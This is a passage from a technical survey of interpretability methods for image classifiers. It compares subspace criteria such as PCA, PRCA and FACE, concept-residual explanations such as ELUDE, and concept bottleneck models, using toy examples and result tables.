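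PRCA can also reduce the effect of heatmap manipulation, a use that doesn't depend on fidelity. Other researchers had shown that tiny changes to a picture can make its heatmap look like a target heatmap from an unrelated image without changing the prediction. Chormai and colleagues manipulated 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers in this way. The heatmap through the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original than to the target, and most of the manipulation appeared in the part of the layer outside that direction. With more directions, the heatmap came to resemble the target.

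### Predictions

The most direct criterion is to choose the subspace that best preserves the outputs. If p(f) holds the classifier's class probabilities and q(Uᵀf) holds those computed from the r scores, the objective is to minimise

E[KL(p(f) ‖ q(Uᵀf))].

The probabilities q can come from rebuilt features and the original head, or from newly learned weights.

In the invented classifier, projecting the features onto the single direction (0, 1, 2)/√5 and applying the original head returns exactly s, so every label and probability stays the same. This direction holds only 4% of the variance, so by PCA's standard it is a very poor summary of the features, even though its fidelity is perfect.

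Rescaling a feature can make the criteria differ more. If the network multiplies f3 by 10 and the head divides the weight on f3 by 10, the classifier gives the same answer for every image, but the variance of f3 rises from 0.25 to 25.

| Criterion | Decision rule | Label agreement | Label agreement after the change of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, one direction | none, then f3 | 50% | 75% |
| PCA, two directions | f2, then f3 | 75% | 75% |
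| PRCA, one direction | f2 + f3, then f2 + 10 × f3 | 90% | 81% |
| Fitted to predictions, one direction | f2 + 2 × f3 | 100% | 100% |

PCA now picks the third feature first, because its variance is the largest. PRCA's result changes too, because the requirement that directions be perpendicular and of length 1 depends on the units, even though the relevance of each feature stays the same. Only the prediction criterion always finds the same rule. Many networks permit this kind of rescaling between layers, so a criterion that depends on it partly reflects the arbitrary scale of the network's features.

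The perfect score is unsurprising, because a two-class linear head always depends on a single direction, the difference between its two weight vectors, and a successful fit recovers that direction. The direction also mixes f2 and f3, which may correspond to unrelated visual properties. An image can score highly because of either, so the images that activate the direction most may not share any one property.

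Fitting the subspace to predictions is also harder, because it usually requires an iterative search that may stop at an inferior solution. PCA and PRCA reduce to eigenvalue problems, which standard software solves exactly. When the weights are newly learned, fitting to predictions can also select a feature that is merely correlated with the answer in the probe images. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept this risk in *ELUDE*, where they fit a subspace to the predictions that labelled attributes leave unexplained.

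An early version of this approach was nonlinear. In *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (2017), Qi, Khorram and Li attached a small explanation network, which they call an XNN, to one layer of a trained classifier. The XNN compresses the layer's features into a few numbers and is trained to recover the original predictions from them. Training for accurate predictions alone would put almost no limit on what the numbers encode, so the XNN is also trained to rebuild some of the original features, and a penalty pushes the numbers to differ from one another. It rebuilds only some of the features because others have nothing to do with the prediction.

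An XNN can preserve more than a flat subspace while using fewer numbers, but its rank doesn't limit how complicated the explanation is, because a flexible enough function can encode two independent properties in one number and decode them later. The extra flexibility is also hard to justify when the features feed into a linear head, which can only use linear structure.

### FACE: adding the outputs to a factorisation

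A method can also combine criteria. *FACE*, by Bhusal and colleagues, starts from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), with A as the table of features, S as the table of scores and D as the table of directions. No entry of S or D may be negative, so each image is a sum of patterns that cannot cancel one another. FACE adds a penalty for changes in the classifier's outputs:

minimise ½‖A − SD‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q), with S ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

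Here p denotes the class probabilities that the original head computes from A, q denotes those it computes from the rebuilt features SD, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

FACE explains one class at a time. It cuts correctly classified images of that class into 64-by-64-pixel patches and passes them through the network to obtain A. The fast update rules that usually solve NMF don't work with the added penalty because the penalty's gradient depends on the head. FACE instead takes a small gradient descent step, sets any negative entries to zero, and repeats until the total loss changes by less than 0.001. With 1,500 images of one class and 25 directions, this took about 26 seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

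A subspace can reconstruct an image's features with little error and still not preserve the classifier's predictions. If δ is the error in the reconstructed features, a linear head with weight matrix W changes the class scores by Wδ, or by αWδ if it multiplies its scores by a constant α before the softmax. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that however small δ is, a large enough α or W can change the probabilities a lot.

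In the invented classifier, for example, an image with features (3, 0.5, −0.5) has s = −0.5, so the softmax gives class A a probability of 0.38. Keeping two principal components drops f3, which raises s to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. If the head's weights were ten times larger, dropping f3 would raise the probability from 0.007 to 0.993.

For a fixed head, the class scores change by at most the length of δ times the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, so a small enough error keeps the change small. But no single error threshold is safe for every network.

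Pinsker's inequality limits the summed differences in probability to √(2 × KL). Bhusal and colleagues present this as a guarantee, but nothing ensures that the fit will reach a small divergence. The inequality also holds for every other method. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet34, the limit is 0.66 for FACE, 0.69 for CRAFT and 0.85 for ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues. The differences can never add up to more than 2, so the bound adds no information once the divergence reaches 2.

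They also claim that a small divergence keeps the softmax almost linear around the rebuilt features. This doesn't follow, because a function can have nearly equal outputs at two points and still curve between or around them.

The comparison used 10,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, 5,000 COCO pictures of everyday objects from five classes, and 4,000 CelebA celebrity portraits, grouped by hair colour or by whether the person wore a hat. The networks classified all of these images correctly, and every method had 25 directions. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error of the rebuilt features, and lower values are better throughout.

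| Network and images | Error: ICE | Error: CRAFT | Error: FACE | KL: ICE | KL: CRAFT | KL: FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, ImageNet | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ResNet34, COCO | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| ResNet34, CelebA | 0.148 | 0.498 | 0.375 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.117 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
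| MobileNetV2, COCO | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| MobileNetV2, CelebA | 0.135 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE has the lowest divergence in all six rows. It beats CRAFT by a little in the first row and by much more in the others, especially for the portraits. The tradeoff is a higher reconstruction error than ICE's in every row and CRAFT's in the first two. In the ResNet34 tests on ImageNet and COCO, FACE kept the correct label for every image.

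It also had the best insertion and deletion scores. With the ResNet34 on ImageNet, its deletion score was 0.891, against 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.484 for ICE. Its lead over CRAFT was narrower on the portraits, at 0.635 to 0.604, with standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.036.

It is difficult to tell how much of this comes from the added penalty. In one experiment on ImageNet, Bhusal and colleagues varied λ from 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively zero, to 10²⁰. The divergence was 0.302 at every setting up to 10⁻⁵, the value they favour for ImageNet. Above that it was always higher, reaching 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. So the penalty never reduced the divergence, which is the quantity it penalises. A larger λ can't produce a larger divergence at the true minimum of the objective, so the search must have stopped somewhere else. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that the optimisation works poorly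 when it has to match probabilities over many classes.

The results depend heavily on where the search starts. FACE starts from a non-negative approximation based on the singular value decomposition of A. For the class "golf", this gave a divergence of 0.09, while a random start gave 1.49 and cut the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39. Something other than the penalty may also separate the methods. CRAFT minimizes only the error in rebuilding the features, so under equal conditions its error should be no higher than FACE's, but it is higher in four of the six rows.

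Other results support the penalty. Replacing the KL term with the squared error of the raw class scores raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315. For the portraits, which have only four classes, insertion and deletion scores kept improving as λ increased to about 10⁵. The case for FACE's objective is therefore reasonably good when there are few classes but unsettled for ImageNet. The best λ for the portraits and the best λ for ImageNet differ by a factor of ten billion, and Bhusal and colleagues preferred values that gave high insertion and deletion scores, which they also use to compare the methods.

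Bhusal and colleagues did not run a user study, and they acknowledge that they don't know how the penalty affects people's understanding. This matters because FACE's directions can be less intuitive. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's leading direction highlights hair, ICE's highlights the forehead and FACE's highlights facial features. They infer that the network relies on the face. This is plausible because age shows in both the hair and the face, but testing it would require portraits in which only one of the two has been changed.

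### Directions from the weights

PCA looks only at the features. The opposite approach looks only at the head, and finds its directions without any images. Subtracting the average of the class weight vectors from each of them shifts all scores equally, which changes no probability. The singular value decomposition then writes the resulting table as

W = σ₁ a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂ a₂b₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

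Each b is a direction in feature space, each a is the pattern of class scores that this direction produces, and σ is the strength of the effect. Keeping the first r terms gives the rank-r table closest to W in squared error. The invented classifier has only one term, and its direction, (0, 1, 2)/√5, is the one that preserves every answer. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of analysis from fully connected to convolutional layers, and uses the singular vectors with the largest singular values to identify what is most important in a network.

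These directions don't depend on a probe dataset, so a biased or unusual one can't distort them, though it can still distort their interpretation, which requires images. Their weakness is that, with three or more classes, the head may put its largest weights on features that barely vary. Suppose three classes have the scores f1, 3 × f3 and 0. The first singular direction lies close to f3, because f3 has the larger weight. But f1 has a standard deviation of 3 and f3 one of 0.5, so f1 typically moves its class score by 3, and f3 by only 1.5.

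Combining the feature covariance matrix C with the classifier's weights W solves this problem. The singular vectors of W × C^½ identify the subspace that minimises the average squared error in the class scores. This is equivalent to running PCA on the class scores, and it needs no search. However, minimising this error is still different from preserving the predictions, because an error in the score of a class that has no chance of being predicted counts as much as an error between the two highest-scoring classes.

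### Decomposing contributions instead of features

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead replace each feature in the table with its contribution to the output before looking for structure. Their method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to divide the top class's score for each image among the channels of an internal layer. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a blank starting point to the actual value, so that the contributions sum to the score.

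For a linear head, the contribution is the feature multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. In the invented classifier, measured for the decision between A and B, the three contributions are 0, ±f2 and ±2 × f3, with the sign depending on the class chosen. The large but irrelevant f1 contributes nothing, and the contributions of f2 and f3 have the same mean square, matching the two features' equal influence on the decision. Multiplying f3 by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 no longer changes the result.

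Melander and colleagues computed contributions at many layers of a ResNet50 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. At every layer, fewer channels accounted for most of the total contribution than for most of the total activation. But the few channels that matter for any one image differ from class to class, and after averaging within classes, contributions needed more principal components than activations to reach 95% of the variance.

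CODEC accordingly trains a sparse autoencoder instead of looking for a low-rank subspace. The autoencoder has three times as many patterns, or modes, as the layer has channels, but only a few can be active for each image. The modes reproduced the contributions about as well as a matching set of modes reproduced the activations (average R² of 0.85 and 0.84, respectively).

The contribution modes correlated more closely with ImageNet classes than the activation modes did, particularly in the middle of the network. Part of this advantage is probably built in, because each image's contributions already depend on which class the network chose. Melander and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention, in which they switched off 2% of the channels, picked from the two modes most closely related to the class "black widow". The network largely lost its ability to recognise black widows, while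 its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. Across the 1,000 classes, switching off channels chosen from contribution modes disabled the target class more efficiently than switching off channels chosen from activation modes.

This advantage should matter most in earlier layers, since before a linear head the weights already supply the information that activations lack.

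## Learning a subspace for what labelled attributes leave unexplained

Many image collections already have labels for things such as beds, skies and trees. A method that ignores these labels may use up its directions on attributes that are already labelled. The alternative is to reproduce as many of the classifier's predictions as possible with the labelled attributes, then look for new directions only to explain the rest.

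### Interpretable Basis Decomposition

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, applied this idea to the head's weights. They write the weight vector w of a class as

w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + e,

where each q is the direction of a labelled concept, each s is a positive number, and e, the residual, is the part that the chosen concepts can't supply.

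To find the concept directions, Zhou and colleagues trained 660 linear classifiers on Broden, a collection of densely labelled images that includes ADE20k. Each classifier predicts whether a particular object or object part is present at a given position in the feature maps. The method then builds the sum one concept at a time, each time adding the concept that shortens e the most. They allow only positive weights because they consider the absence of a concept harder to understand than its presence.

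Suppose direction *a* in the toy network, (0.6, 0.8, 0), detects beds. The "bedroom" weights (1, 1, 0) are then 1.4 × *a* plus a small residual, (0.16, −0.12, 0). The "kitchen" weights (0, 1, 2) are 0.8 × *a* plus a large residual, (−0.48, 0.36, 2). Beds also count as evidence for a kitchen in this decomposition, but only because *a* and the "kitchen" weights both include feature 2. A similar overlap might explain some odd results on real networks. Zhou and colleagues found that "airplane" contributed to a VGG16's prediction of "crosswalk" for one photograph, and took this as a sign that the network was right for the wrong reasons.

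Because the head is linear, the same split applies to each class score. For one photograph of a living room, the wall contributed 24.8%, the sofa 9.3%, the table 6.25% and the residual 40.2%. For a ResNet50 scene classifier, the mean residual was 65.9%. (*ELUDE* mistakenly cites this figure as the share the method explains.) Zhou and colleagues add that even a very large dictionary of concepts might not eliminate the residual, because a network can use visual features that match no natural human concept.

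The residuals are also hard to study because each class has its own, so a head with 365 classes can leave up to 365 different directions to interpret.

### ELUDE's two fits

In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues replaced the concept directions with yes-or-no attribute labels from people, allowed negative weights, and required whatever the labels left unexplained in each class to lie in one small subspace shared by all the classes.

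Let A(x) be the list of labels for image x, with 1 for each attribute that is present and 0 for each that is absent. The explanation's class scores are the sum of an attribute part and a remainder:

W_AᵀA(x) + VᵀUf(x).

As before, Uf(x) holds the image's scores on the r directions, and V turns them into class scores. The fit minimises the cross-entropy CE(ŷ, scores), which is the negative natural log of the probability the explanation assigns to ŷ, the class the classifier predicted.

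Fitting the attribute part and the remainder together doesn't work, because if the classifier has a linear head, the remainder can copy it. The explanation then reproduces every prediction with W_A set to zero, and assigns no weight to the attributes even when the classifier depends on one of them, such as sky. Limiting the remainder's rank is not enough to prevent this. A two-class linear head depends on a single direction, so even a one-dimensional remainder could replace the attributes entirely.

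Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore fit the two parts in order.

1. Choose W_A to minimise Σ CE(ŷ, W_AᵀA(x)) + λ‖W_A‖₁. The penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights, sets many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on few attributes.
2. Keep W_A fixed, and choose U and V to minimise Σ CE(ŷ, W_AᵀA(x) + VᵀUf(x)), where U has only r rows.

They set λ near the point where adding more attributes stopped improving agreement much, and chose r by a rule of thumb based on the number of attributes in use.

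### How much the attributes reproduce

The scene experiments used 11,839 ADE20k images for fitting, 3,947 for tuning and 3,947 for testing. For the two-class and sixteen-class classifiers, the candidates were the 112 objects and object parts that appeared in at least 150 of the fitting images.

For the indoor/outdoor classifier, six attributes were enough to match 95.7% of the predictions, against an upper limit of 97.7%. The weights are sky 2.14, tree 1.44, building 0.87, ceiling −0.61, wall −1.32 and floor −1.59, with positive values counting towards "outdoor". Leaving out the constant, a picture with sky, trees and a building scores 4.45, while one with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52. A courtyard with sky, a building, a wall and a floor scores 0.10, so its attributes barely favour "outdoor".

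For sixteen scene groups, 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the classifier's predictions, against a ceiling of 78.0%. The table gives this share for some of the groups.

| Scene group | Predictions reproduced | Top attributes (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Home or hotel | 99.0% | bed, sky, sink |
| Towns and commercial buildings | 93.5% | building, skyscraper, wall |
| Water, ice or snow | 60.6% | wall, building, floor |
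| Shopping and dining | 12.4% | sky, shelf, person |
| Cultural or historical | 6.5% | floor, building, car |
| Indoor culture | 0% | sky, tree |
| Indoor sports and leisure | 0% | sky |

The attributes never reproduced a prediction in seven of the sixteen groups, and the average across groups is 21%. The overall figure of 46.2% is higher because the probe images contain more homes and hotels than most other scenes.

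For several of the missing groups, the available attributes can't separate one class from another. The only attribute with any weight for indoor sports is sky, which counts against it, but offices and museums have no sky either. The scikit-learn solver that Ramaswamy and colleagues used probably made this worse. It fits a separate yes-or-no classifier for each group, so a rare group with weak evidence gets a low score for every image and is never predicted.

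The pattern was similar for the full classifier with 365 scenes, where *ELUDE* used the same 660 attributes as Zhou and colleagues. The classifier predicted 121 of the scenes more than 25 times each. The attributes reproduced none of the predictions for 46 of these scenes and more than 80% for eight, all of them home interiors or urban and road scenes. For "jail cell", both methods listed the grille door, but Zhou and colleagues' list also included a ticket window and a water tank, while *ELUDE*'s included a bar, a sink and a bed.

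The negative weights may explain some of the differences. In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the concepts selected with a positive-only rule generally did not overlap with those selected without it.

### Testing a concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a network that first predicts labelled concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone, so the labelled concepts are supposed to be sufficient. The two steps can be trained separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training lets the network adjust its concept predictions to improve the final answer.

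Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a jointly trained bottleneck model that recognises 200 bird species through 112 attributes, such as bill shape and throat colour. An explanation based on the true attribute labels matched only 29.4% of the model's predictions, compared with 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds. Adding eight learned directions to the explanation raised its agreement with the bottleneck model to more than 80%.

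They also compared the ten most important attributes for each species in their explanation with the ten that had the largest weights in the bottleneck. On average, only two matched. One explanation they suggest is that the bottleneck's concept values carry extra information. A number that nominally measures "orange bill" can take any value, and small variations can help to identify the species. Koh and colleagues had found that forcing the values towards yes or no reduced accuracy considerably.

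The low figure may also come from the labels. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) used 112 attributes from the same bird collection, but with identical labels for every picture of a species. A linear classifier given those labels named the species correctly every time. With such labels, an attribute-only explanation could match the bottleneck whenever the bottleneck was right. The 29.4% therefore suggests that Ramaswamy and colleagues' labels varied from picture to picture, or that about 17 images per species were too few for fitting. Either way, the figure doesn't directly measure how much of the bottleneck's reasoning involves the attributes.

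The comparison between the two networks is also only weak evidence that the bottleneck relies more on attributes. The 2.8-point gap is about 32 of the roughly 1,160 test pictures, so it could be due to chance.

### What the remainder contained

To interpret the remainder, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the highest- and lowest-scoring images on each direction. With four directions for the sixteen-group classifier, castle-like buildings scored highest on one direction and people eating scored lowest on another. With eight, they also found shop windows and golf courses. These are plausible candidates for what the attributes miss, though whether such images are reliable evidence for naming a direction is a separate question. None of them is among the 29 attributes, and castles would help with the "cultural or historical" group, where the attributes had reproduced only 6.5% of the predictions.

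In the bird bottleneck, the roadrunner genus *Geococcyx*, the scissor-tailed flycatcher and the rock wren each stood out at one end of a direction. The attributes alone had never reproduced a prediction of any of these birds, so the remainder filled gaps in the explanation. But a direction that picks out rock wrens only repeats the class name and doesn't explain how the network recognises them, whereas "castle" describes something visible that could count towards a class. The same problem arose when Ramaswamy and colleagues ranked images by the remainder's total score for a class. The ranking pointed to shop windows for "shopping and dining", but for "indoor culture" it mostly gave galleries, which are a kind of scene within that group.

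As a second test, Ramaswamy and colleagues used Grad-CAM heatmaps, which weight the feature maps by gradients, to compare the regions behind the classifier's prediction with those behind the remainder. The remainder's maps often highlighted the edges of a picture rather than the objects in the middle. To measure this, they kept the strongest quarter of each map and computed its overlap with each labelled object, as the shared area divided by the combined area. The average overlap was 8.8% for the classifier and 6.5% for the remainder, and the remainder's was lower for 21 of 29 objects.

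Both averages are small, partly because the test keeps a quarter of the picture. An object covering 5% of the image can't score above 20%, even if the map highlights all of it. The drop from 8.8% to 6.5% still fits the idea that the attributes already account for some of the evidence from labelled objects. But the exceptions were mostly background labels such as wall, sky, floor and ceiling, which the attribute part also relies on heavily, so the remainder is not confined to regions without labels. One possible reason is that the features can distinguish castle stone from bathroom tiles, while a "wall" label covers both.

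### One subspace for several heads

If the remainder captures something general about the features, a subspace fitted to one task should help to explain others. Ramaswamy and colleagues split the 365-scene classifier into 16 heads, each choosing among the scenes in one group. They dropped two groups in which nearly every prediction was the same scene. For each of the remaining 14 heads, they fitted separate W_A and V and tried four versions of U: one learned for that head, one learned for all 14 together, one taken from the 16-group classifier, and a random projection.

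The subspaces learned for each head did best. The subspace from the sixteen-group classifier did much better than the random projection, even though its training never required it to separate classes such as castle and museum. This is good evidence that the fit captured more than an arbitrary sample of the features.

They also learned U from some of the heads and tested it on the others. A subspace learned from three heads needed 64 dimensions to work about as well as a 16-dimensional one learned from all 14. All the heads came from one network trained on the 365 scenes together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the subspace would suit a head trained later on a new task.

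### Who gets credit for shared information

The attribute part relates human labels to the classifier's predictions without using the network's features, so an attribute can seem to explain a prediction that depends on something else that appears with it.

Suppose a classifier predicts "bedroom" exactly when a picture contains a lamp, and nobody has labelled lamps. Of 100 probe images, 45 contain a lamp and a bed, 5 only a lamp, 5 only a bed, and 45 neither. The rule "bedroom if there is a bed" matches 90 of the 100 predictions. The remainder then learns to detect lamps, and agreement rises to 100%. The classifier ignores beds altogether, so it would be wrong to conclude that beds explain 90% of it and lamps the other 10%.

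In this example, the remainder's lamp score also has a correlation of 0.8 with the bed label, which contradicts the description in *ELUDE* of the learned subspace as uncorrelated with the attributes. The objective does not require them to be uncorrelated.

Fitting the attributes first credits them with all the information they share with the features. If the features were fitted first, with no limit on rank, they could reach the 78.0% ceiling for the sixteen scene groups by themselves, leaving the attributes nothing to add. The 46.2% therefore measures how well a sparse linear rule on these labels can imitate the classifier, not how much the classifier depends on the labelled objects.

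In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that explanations based on true labels tend to select attributes that are common, large and easy to predict from the features. They attribute the bias towards common attributes to the labels themselves. A yes-or-no label that applies to half of the images carries one bit of information, while one that applies to 1% carries only 0.08 bits. This helps to explain why sky, wall and floor appear so often in *ELUDE*. When they compared *ELUDE* with the closest version of *UFO*, the two selected similar attributes for scene groups that were common in the probe images, but overlapped less for rare groups.

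Ramaswamy and colleagues chose true labels because people find "there is a bed" easier to interpret than a fractional score for beds. The bird bottleneck gives another reason, since fractional scores may carry information beyond the attributes they are named after. Labels assigned by people can't carry this extra information from the network, because the network doesn't produce them. But they aren't evidence that the network detects the attribute, and someone has to label every new image before the explanation can predict the classifier's answer.

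Ramaswamy and colleagues warn that the unlabelled concepts are still very important to the explanation, and their results support this, since adding eight directions raised agreement for the sixteen-group classifier from 46.2% to more than 75%.

### Reading the attributes from the features

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) presented a similar two-step method a month before *ELUDE*. The method learns a direction for each concept from 50 pairs of example images and uses the scores on these directions in a sparse linear model. It then holds that model fixed and adds a second linear function of the features to correct the errors. It fits the true class labels instead of the original classifier's predictions, so it produces a new classifier rather than an explanation of the original. It also doesn't limit the rank of the second function.

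The original classifier was 70.1% accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The 170 concepts alone gave 52.0% accuracy, and adding the second function raised this to 68.0%.

The added function can also undo what the concepts contribute, because both are linear in the same features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this in ten cases where the training pictures paired a class with a misleading cue, such as tables that always appeared with dogs. For tables, they set the weight of "dog" to zero and rescaled the other weights. Accuracy on test pictures that lacked the cue rose by 9.3 percentage points without the added function, but by only 5.8 with it. They suggest that the function still contained information about dogs. In a separate study, 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove from models whose concepts came from text descriptions. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points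 without the function and 9.4 with it, so the function doesn't always weaken such edits.

Another problem with reading concepts from the features is that a long list of concept directions can leave a small remainder even if every name on it is wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with random directions. If the features of all images lie in an m-dimensional subspace, the scores along at least m random directions almost surely determine the features exactly. A linear map can then rebuild the features from the scores, and the original head gives the same answers as before, even though the "concepts" mean nothing. In experiments, random directions reached competitive accuracy.

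They also show that directions learned from one image collection can fail on another. They recommend training a classifier to tell the two collections apart. If the classifier does this easily, the concept scores are more likely to be wrong on the new images.

### Turning unnamed directions into named concepts

*ELUDE* suggests naming the concepts found in the remainder and adding them to the attributes, so that fewer unexplained directions are needed. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) automates a version of this using CLIP. CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, so the direction for a word such as "rough" can be used to score images.

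The method starts with a bank of named concepts and adds a few unnamed vectors. For each batch of images, it first updates the weights of the named concepts, then holds those weights fixed while it updates the unnamed vectors and their weights. Next it replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. Each replacement must help with classification, and a penalty pulls it towards the most similar words in a large list of candidates.

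With 237 named concepts and ten discovered ones, accuracy was 88.0% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. An unrestricted linear classifier on the same features reached 88.6%. The discovered concepts raised accuracy from 43.6% to 66.2% on a set of fruit pictures, but only from 59.9% to 62.4% on the bird pictures, where the unrestricted classifier reached 72.1%. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words don't capture the fine differences between species.

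One discovered concept, "nectar", helped separate honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is barely visible in most photographs, so the direction may well respond to flowers. The word nearest to a direction is a hypothesis about what the direction represents, and it still needs testing on new images.

### Measuring and reducing reliance on the residual

A residual can also duplicate the labelled concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied three ways to prevent this during training. One transforms the concept and residual values to make them uncorrelated, another penalises their covariance, and the third penalises their mutual information, which is zero only when they are independent. To detect duplication, they replaced the concept values of one image with those of another. If the concepts are sufficient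 for the task and the model uses them, accuracy should drop sharply. If it doesn't, the residual was supplying the same information.

Penalties like these would enforce the separation that *ELUDE* only describes, but they wouldn't correct how credit is divided between the attributes and the remainder. In the lamp example, the penalty would make the remainder less likely to detect lamps, because lamps and beds occur together. The attributes would still get undeserved credit, and the classifier's real evidence would be harder to find.

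*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) directly measures how much a model depends on the residual. The score is the share of predictions that stay the same when the residual is replaced with a value that doesn't depend on the image. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task for which the concepts were sufficient. Adding a training penalty on the difference between predictions made with the residual and with its replacement reduced this dependence. In a model that judged whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty moved weight from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

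*ELUDE*'s results put a limit on a similar score. For the sixteen-group classifier, agreement was 46.2% without the remainder and more than 75% with a remainder of eight directions, so the two versions of the explanation must give different answers on at least 29% of the images.

Debot and Marra also show that a residual need not contain a missing concept. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when a room has a bed or a desk but not both. The two labels determine the output, but a linear rule can get at most three of the four combinations right, so the residual has to encode how the labels combine. *ELUDE*'s attribute part is also linear, so some of its remainder may be combinations of labelled attributes that a linear rule can't express.

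Marcou and colleagues keep the residual but link it to the concepts. They model concept scores and residual scores as jointly Gaussian and predict the covariance for each image. If a user corrects a concept score, the expected residual also changes. For example, if one concept score and one residual score each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8, raising the concept score by 2 raises the expected residual score by 1.6.

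They tested the model on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, keeping only nine of the 85 labelled concepts. A similar model without a residual was 68.4% accurate. Adding 20 residual variables raised this to 91.8%, close to the 92.5% of an unrestricted network.

The size of the residual mattered more when users corrected the concepts. On birds, with 22 of the 112 attributes, Marcou and colleagues found that correcting the concepts hardly improved a model with 500 residual variables and no special training, but did improve one with 20. This supports keeping the residual small, as *ELUDE* does. But when they added a training penalty for answers that were wrong after the concepts had been corrected, the model with 500 variables responded to corrections about as well as the one with 20.

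## Choosing the directions inside the subspace

Choosing a subspace by variance, relevance or agreement with the classifier's predictions doesn't determine which directions inside it people should interpret. Different sets of directions can give the same class scores but different top-scoring images.

### Same predictions, different top images

In an explanation with class scores VᵀUf, the rows of U are the directions, and V holds the weights from direction scores to classes. Let M be any r-by-r table that has an inverse. Replace U by MU and V by M⁻ᵀV, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. The new class scores are

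(M⁻ᵀV)ᵀ(MU)f = VᵀM⁻¹MUf = VᵀUf.

M and its inverse cancel, so no class score changes for any image, inside or outside the probe dataset.

Suppose an explanation has one direction that responds to beds and one that responds to stoves. The weights on their scores are (2, 1) for "bedroom" and (1, 2) for "kitchen". If M replaces the two scores with their sum and difference, the weights become (1.5, 0.5) for "bedroom" and (1.5, −0.5) for "kitchen".

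| Image | Scores for beds and stoves | Sum and difference | "Bedroom" score, either way | "Kitchen" score, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room | 5 and 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Galley kitchen | 0 and 4 | 4 and −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Studio flat | 4 and 3 | 7 and 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Staff room | 1 and 2 | 3 and −1 | 4 | 5 |

For the studio flat, the "bedroom" score is 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 with the original directions and 1.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 11 with the new ones. But the top-ranked image depends on the direction. The hotel room ranks first for beds, the galley kitchen for stoves, and the studio flat for their sum. Someone who saw the studio flat ranked first might call the sum direction "cluttered rooms". Reversing the sign of the sum would rank the staff room first, so each of the four images ranks first on some direction in this subspace.

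Fidelity alone therefore isn't enough to choose the directions. Label agreement, KL divergence and completeness depend only on the outputs, which are the same for both versions of the explanation. Insertion and deletion tests distinguish the two versions because they switch directions on and off individually. However, for a single class and a linear head, the best direction for a deletion test is the class's own weight vector. Deleting it removes all the evidence for the class at once, but a reader learns only the class name from it.

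*ELUDE* has this problem because its second fit depends on U and V only through the product VᵀU, so different sets of directions that give the same product fit equally well. Ramaswamy and colleagues found images of castles and of people eating at the ends of their directions. These images do reflect real features of those directions, but another run could find the same subspace with different images at the ends.

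With eight directions, M contains 64 numbers. Eight of these only rescale the scores, which leaves 56 that can change the ranking of the images. Requiring the directions to be perpendicular and of length 1 reduces M to a rotation (possibly with a reflection), which has 28 adjustable angles. Every method needs a further condition to determine these angles.

### Uncorrelated or independent scores

PCA can choose M for a subspace that another criterion has already selected, without reducing fidelity. It finds perpendicular directions whose scores are uncorrelated and orders them by variance. If the variances all differ, this determines each direction except for its sign.

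The chosen directions are unstable when two variances are close. Suppose two uncorrelated scores have variances of 4.1 and 4.0. If they have a covariance of 0.1 in a particular sample of images by chance, the leading component turns by 32 degrees. With variances of 9 and 1, the same covariance would turn it by less than one degree.

PCA also assumes that the network represents separate visual properties as directions at right angles to each other. Fel and colleagues doubt this for images of a single class, whose features form a cluster in the last layer. They add that PCA may miss a property that every image shares, such as the head in photographs of dogs, because that property contributes little variation.

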